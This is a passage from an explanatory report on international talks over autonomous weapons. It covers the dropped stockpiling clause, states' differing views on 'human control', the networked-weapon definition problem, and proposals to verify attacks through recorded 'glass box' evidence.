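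The chair had also dropped a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not lawfully be used. Cuba, Germany and several others regretted this. The change weakens verification only modestly, because inspectors can't identify most such weapons in a warehouse anyway, but the paragraph would have given them a reason to inspect stockpiles. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had modelled the paragraph on the cluster bomb treaty, but that an earlier version already lacked that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

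A more basic obstacle is that governments don't agree on what a state would have to prove. According to UN transcripts, Russia supported human control at the preparatory meeting but said each state should decide its form and methods, and Turkey said the final report should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that the United States refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A recording can show that a pilot marked a truck and how long the pilot looked at it, but not whether the pilot acted in good faith. And if every state chooses its own form of control, inspectors won't know which recordings to ask for.

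The agreed definition also creates a practical problem. It describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance what belongs to it. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme puts one glass box on the console and another on the weapon. If one drone finds a truck, a server identifies it and a second drone attacks it, those two boxes could fail to record the step where software chose the target.

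Altmann suggests that states could start recording attacks voluntarily and give the hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would later confirm that a recording was authentic. A government that did this in 2027 could answer an accusation in 2028 with evidence from the day of the attack, even if the convention had still not agreed on a rule.
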